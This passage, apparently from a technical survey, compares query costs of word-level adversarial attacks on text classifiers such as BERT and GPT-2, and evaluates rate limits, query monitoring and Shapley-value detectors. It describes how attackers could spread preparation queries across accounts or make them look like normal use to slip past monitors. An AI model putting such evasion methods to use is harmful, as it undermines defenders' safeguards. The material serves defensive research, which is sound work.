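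| TextFooler, WordCNN, IMDB | 215 | 228 | 94% | 77% |
| WordNet synonyms, DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 20 | 29 | 69% | – |
| WordNet synonyms, GPT-2, IMDB | 215 | 377 | 57% | – |
| WordNet synonyms, DeBERTa, IMDB | 215 | 87 | 247% | – |

Against BERT, Explain2Attack stayed well within the threshold on IMDB but went just over it on MR, where the total rose slightly.

The last three rows come from Belde and colleagues' tests, where the attack tries a word's WordNet synonyms in turn and stops as soon as one changes the label. This attack tests fewer replacements, so ranking takes a larger share of the queries. On IMDB, that share ranges from 36% against GPT-2 to 71% against DeBERTa, compared with about a fifth for TextFooler against BERT. These shares are approximate because the query counts cover only successful attacks, which may involve shorter reviews. When ranking takes such a large share,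 even a mediocre query-free ranking reduces the total number of queries.

An attacker can also save queries without a new ranking method. *FastWordBug* (2020) uses parts of speech to reduce calls to the model, since some kinds of word influence the prediction more than others. TextFooler discards stop words such as "the" only after scoring every word. If half of a 215-word review consisted of stop words, discarding them before scoring would save about 107 queries, as many as Explain2Attack saved, and would leave the order of the other words unchanged.

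### When preparation pays off

Preparation queries add a fixed cost, which the attacker recovers over many texts:

texts needed to break even = preparation queries / queries saved per text

In the follow-up to Explain2Attack, Hossam and colleagues sent 5,000 texts to WordCNN in preparation and reduced the average number of queries per attack on IMDB from 402.5 to 382.6. The 19.9 queries saved per text add up to the 5,000 used in preparation after about 251 texts. The same calculation gives very different results for other methods.

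| Preparation | Preparation queries | Queries saved per text | Texts to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRank, IMDB | 23,000 | 190 | 121 |
| Explain2Attack follow-up, 5,000 texts, WordCNN, IMDB | 5,000 | 19.9 | 251 |
| Explain2Attack follow-up, 5,000 texts, WordLSTM, Amazon MR | 5,000 | 11.5 | 435 |
| Explain2Attack follow-up, all Yelp texts, WordCNN, IMDB | 560,000 | 56.9 | 9,842 |
| ABPguide, BERT, IMDB | 46.8 million | 4,653 | 10,060 |

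The savings are relative to different baselines. The baseline for the three follow-up rows is the original Explain2Attack, which needs no preparation queries, so these rows show the savings from the extra preparation. In the other two cases with 5,000 texts, the average number of queries rose slightly, so the preparation never reduces the total. CRank's row is based on the 23,000-word vocabulary that Marzban and colleagues counted, and on the assumption that the reported averages leave out the queries for scoring words. It doesn't account for CRank's lower success rate on IMDB.

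The rule counts all queries equally, but an attacker may value them differently. The attacker can make preparation queries weeks in advance and from several accounts, but may have to make the queries for a particular text in a short time. Under a cap of 50 messages a day, 5,000 preparation queries from one account would take 100 days.

### What query monitoring can catch

Yu and colleagues argue that a company can block an attacker who sends too many queries in a short time, and Hossam and colleagues say that such queries raise suspicion. Neither group tested a monitoring system, and a literature search found no study that measures how well a monitor for text classifiers detects attacks with different rankings. The evidence mentioned in the first section mostly concerns images, and its one claim about text is that query counting misses word-level attacks that use about a thousand queries.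 Conclusions for defenders therefore depend mainly on working out what queries each attack would send.

Explain2Attack ranks words without querying the target model, but it still sends the model over 800 near-copies of an IMDB review while testing replacements. A monitor that could catch TextFooler should therefore usually catch it too. ABPguide sends about 28, SEP-Attack at most ten and VDBA one, so a cap of 100 queries per text would rarely affect these three.

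Preparation queries also differ in how easy they are to detect. CRank's queries are single words surrounded by masks, which few real users would send, so a simple input filter could reject them. Collecting ABP records on the target means running thousands of full PWWS attacks, the most conspicuous pattern of the three. The Explain2Attack follow-up sends ordinary, unrelated reviews, each once. These would look like normal use to a monitor that checks for similar inputs, and only a limit on total volume would slow them down.

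Monitoring and rate limits thus help against attacks that search by querying the target model, but they cannot detect a ranking or a finished text that the attacker made elsewhere. To counter those, a defender has to examine the submitted text itself or train a more robust model.

### Detecting altered texts by their Shapley values

A defender can compute Shapley values as well as an attacker can, and has the target model to compute them on. Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, used them to recognise altered texts. Their method has four steps:

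1. Train a text classifier, in this case a bidirectional LSTM that reads up to 100 tokens.
2. Use PWWS to make adversarial versions of the texts.
3. Estimate the Shapley value of every token for every label, for both original and altered texts.
4. Train a second, simpler model to tell the two kinds of text apart from these values alone.

The idea is that replacing a few words changes how the classifier uses the whole text, even when readers barely notice the change. On AG News, the values of unaltered texts formed four clusters, one per topic, while those of most altered texts fell into a fifth.

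The F1 scores below combine missed attacks and false alarms into one number, where 1 is best. FGWS is an earlier detector that looks for rare words.

| Detector | AG News | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on Shapley values | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Random forest on Shapley values | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine on Shapley values | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
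| FGWS | – | 0.77 | 0.63 | – |

The detector did best on long reviews and worst on the short texts of SST-2. It needed only about 3,000 to 4,000 examples to approach its best performance on a given dataset. The Yelp result is less certain because the Yelp set has 940 examples, and only a fifth of them were used for testing.

Half of the test texts were altered, a far higher share than under normal conditions. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both altered and unaltered texts, and one text in 1,000 is adversarial. Among 1,000 texts, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and would probably catch the one attack. A company could use such a detector to choose texts for further checks, but it would be poorly suited to rejecting them automatically.

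Detectors also transferred poorly between datasets. One trained on IMDB scored 0.56 on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 scored 0.42 on IMDB. A detector trained on Yelp did better, scoring 0.71 on IMDB and 0.66 on SST-2. Flagging every text in a balanced set gives an F1 score of 0.67 for the altered class, and guessing at random gives about 0.50. The transfer results between IMDB and SST-2 are therefore close to useless, even though both datasets contain film reviews.

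Huber and colleagues tested their detector only on PWWS, which may make detection easier. PWWS stops as soon as the label changes, which tends to leave the classifier with low confidence. For each label, the Shapley values add up to the classifier's confidence minus its average output, so the detector could partly be recognising low confidence. Huber and colleagues don't compare the detector with a simple confidence threshold. SEP-Attack pushes texts well past its substitutes' decision boundaries, and these texts may be harder to detect if the target is confident in the wrong label. No one appears to have tested the detector against query-free attacks or on a transformer.

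An attacker who knows about such a detector can also try to deceive it with an explanation-preserving attack, in which the altered words change the prediction but keep low importance scores. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) addresses this for classifiers that take a majority vote over many random samples of a text's words, with the rest masked. Ordinary Shapley values are impractical for such a classifier because each explanation takes M evaluations, and each evaluation takes N predictions, one for each sample. Both numbers can exceed 1,000, so explaining one text can take over a million predictions.

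EnsembleSHAP reuses the votes that the classifier has already collected. The score of word i in a text of d words is

α_i = (1/d) · (share of the samples containing word i that vote for the predicted label)

If 90 of the 100 samples containing "dreary" vote for the predicted label, the word's score in a 20-word text is 0.90/20 = 0.045. A word in the same text with 60 such votes out of 100 scores 0.03. Calculating the scores adds about 0.03 seconds per text.

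All the samples have the same size, so with exact averages this produces the same order as Pope and Fern's fixed-size coalitions, which compare the samples that contain a word with those that don't. A defender can therefore use much the same ranking as an attacker, but to find the words that someone has already changed. Wang and Jia prove that if an attacker changes the prediction by altering a few words, the highest-ranked words must include some of the altered ones. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker chose those words, so it also covers words chosen from a ranking made without queries.
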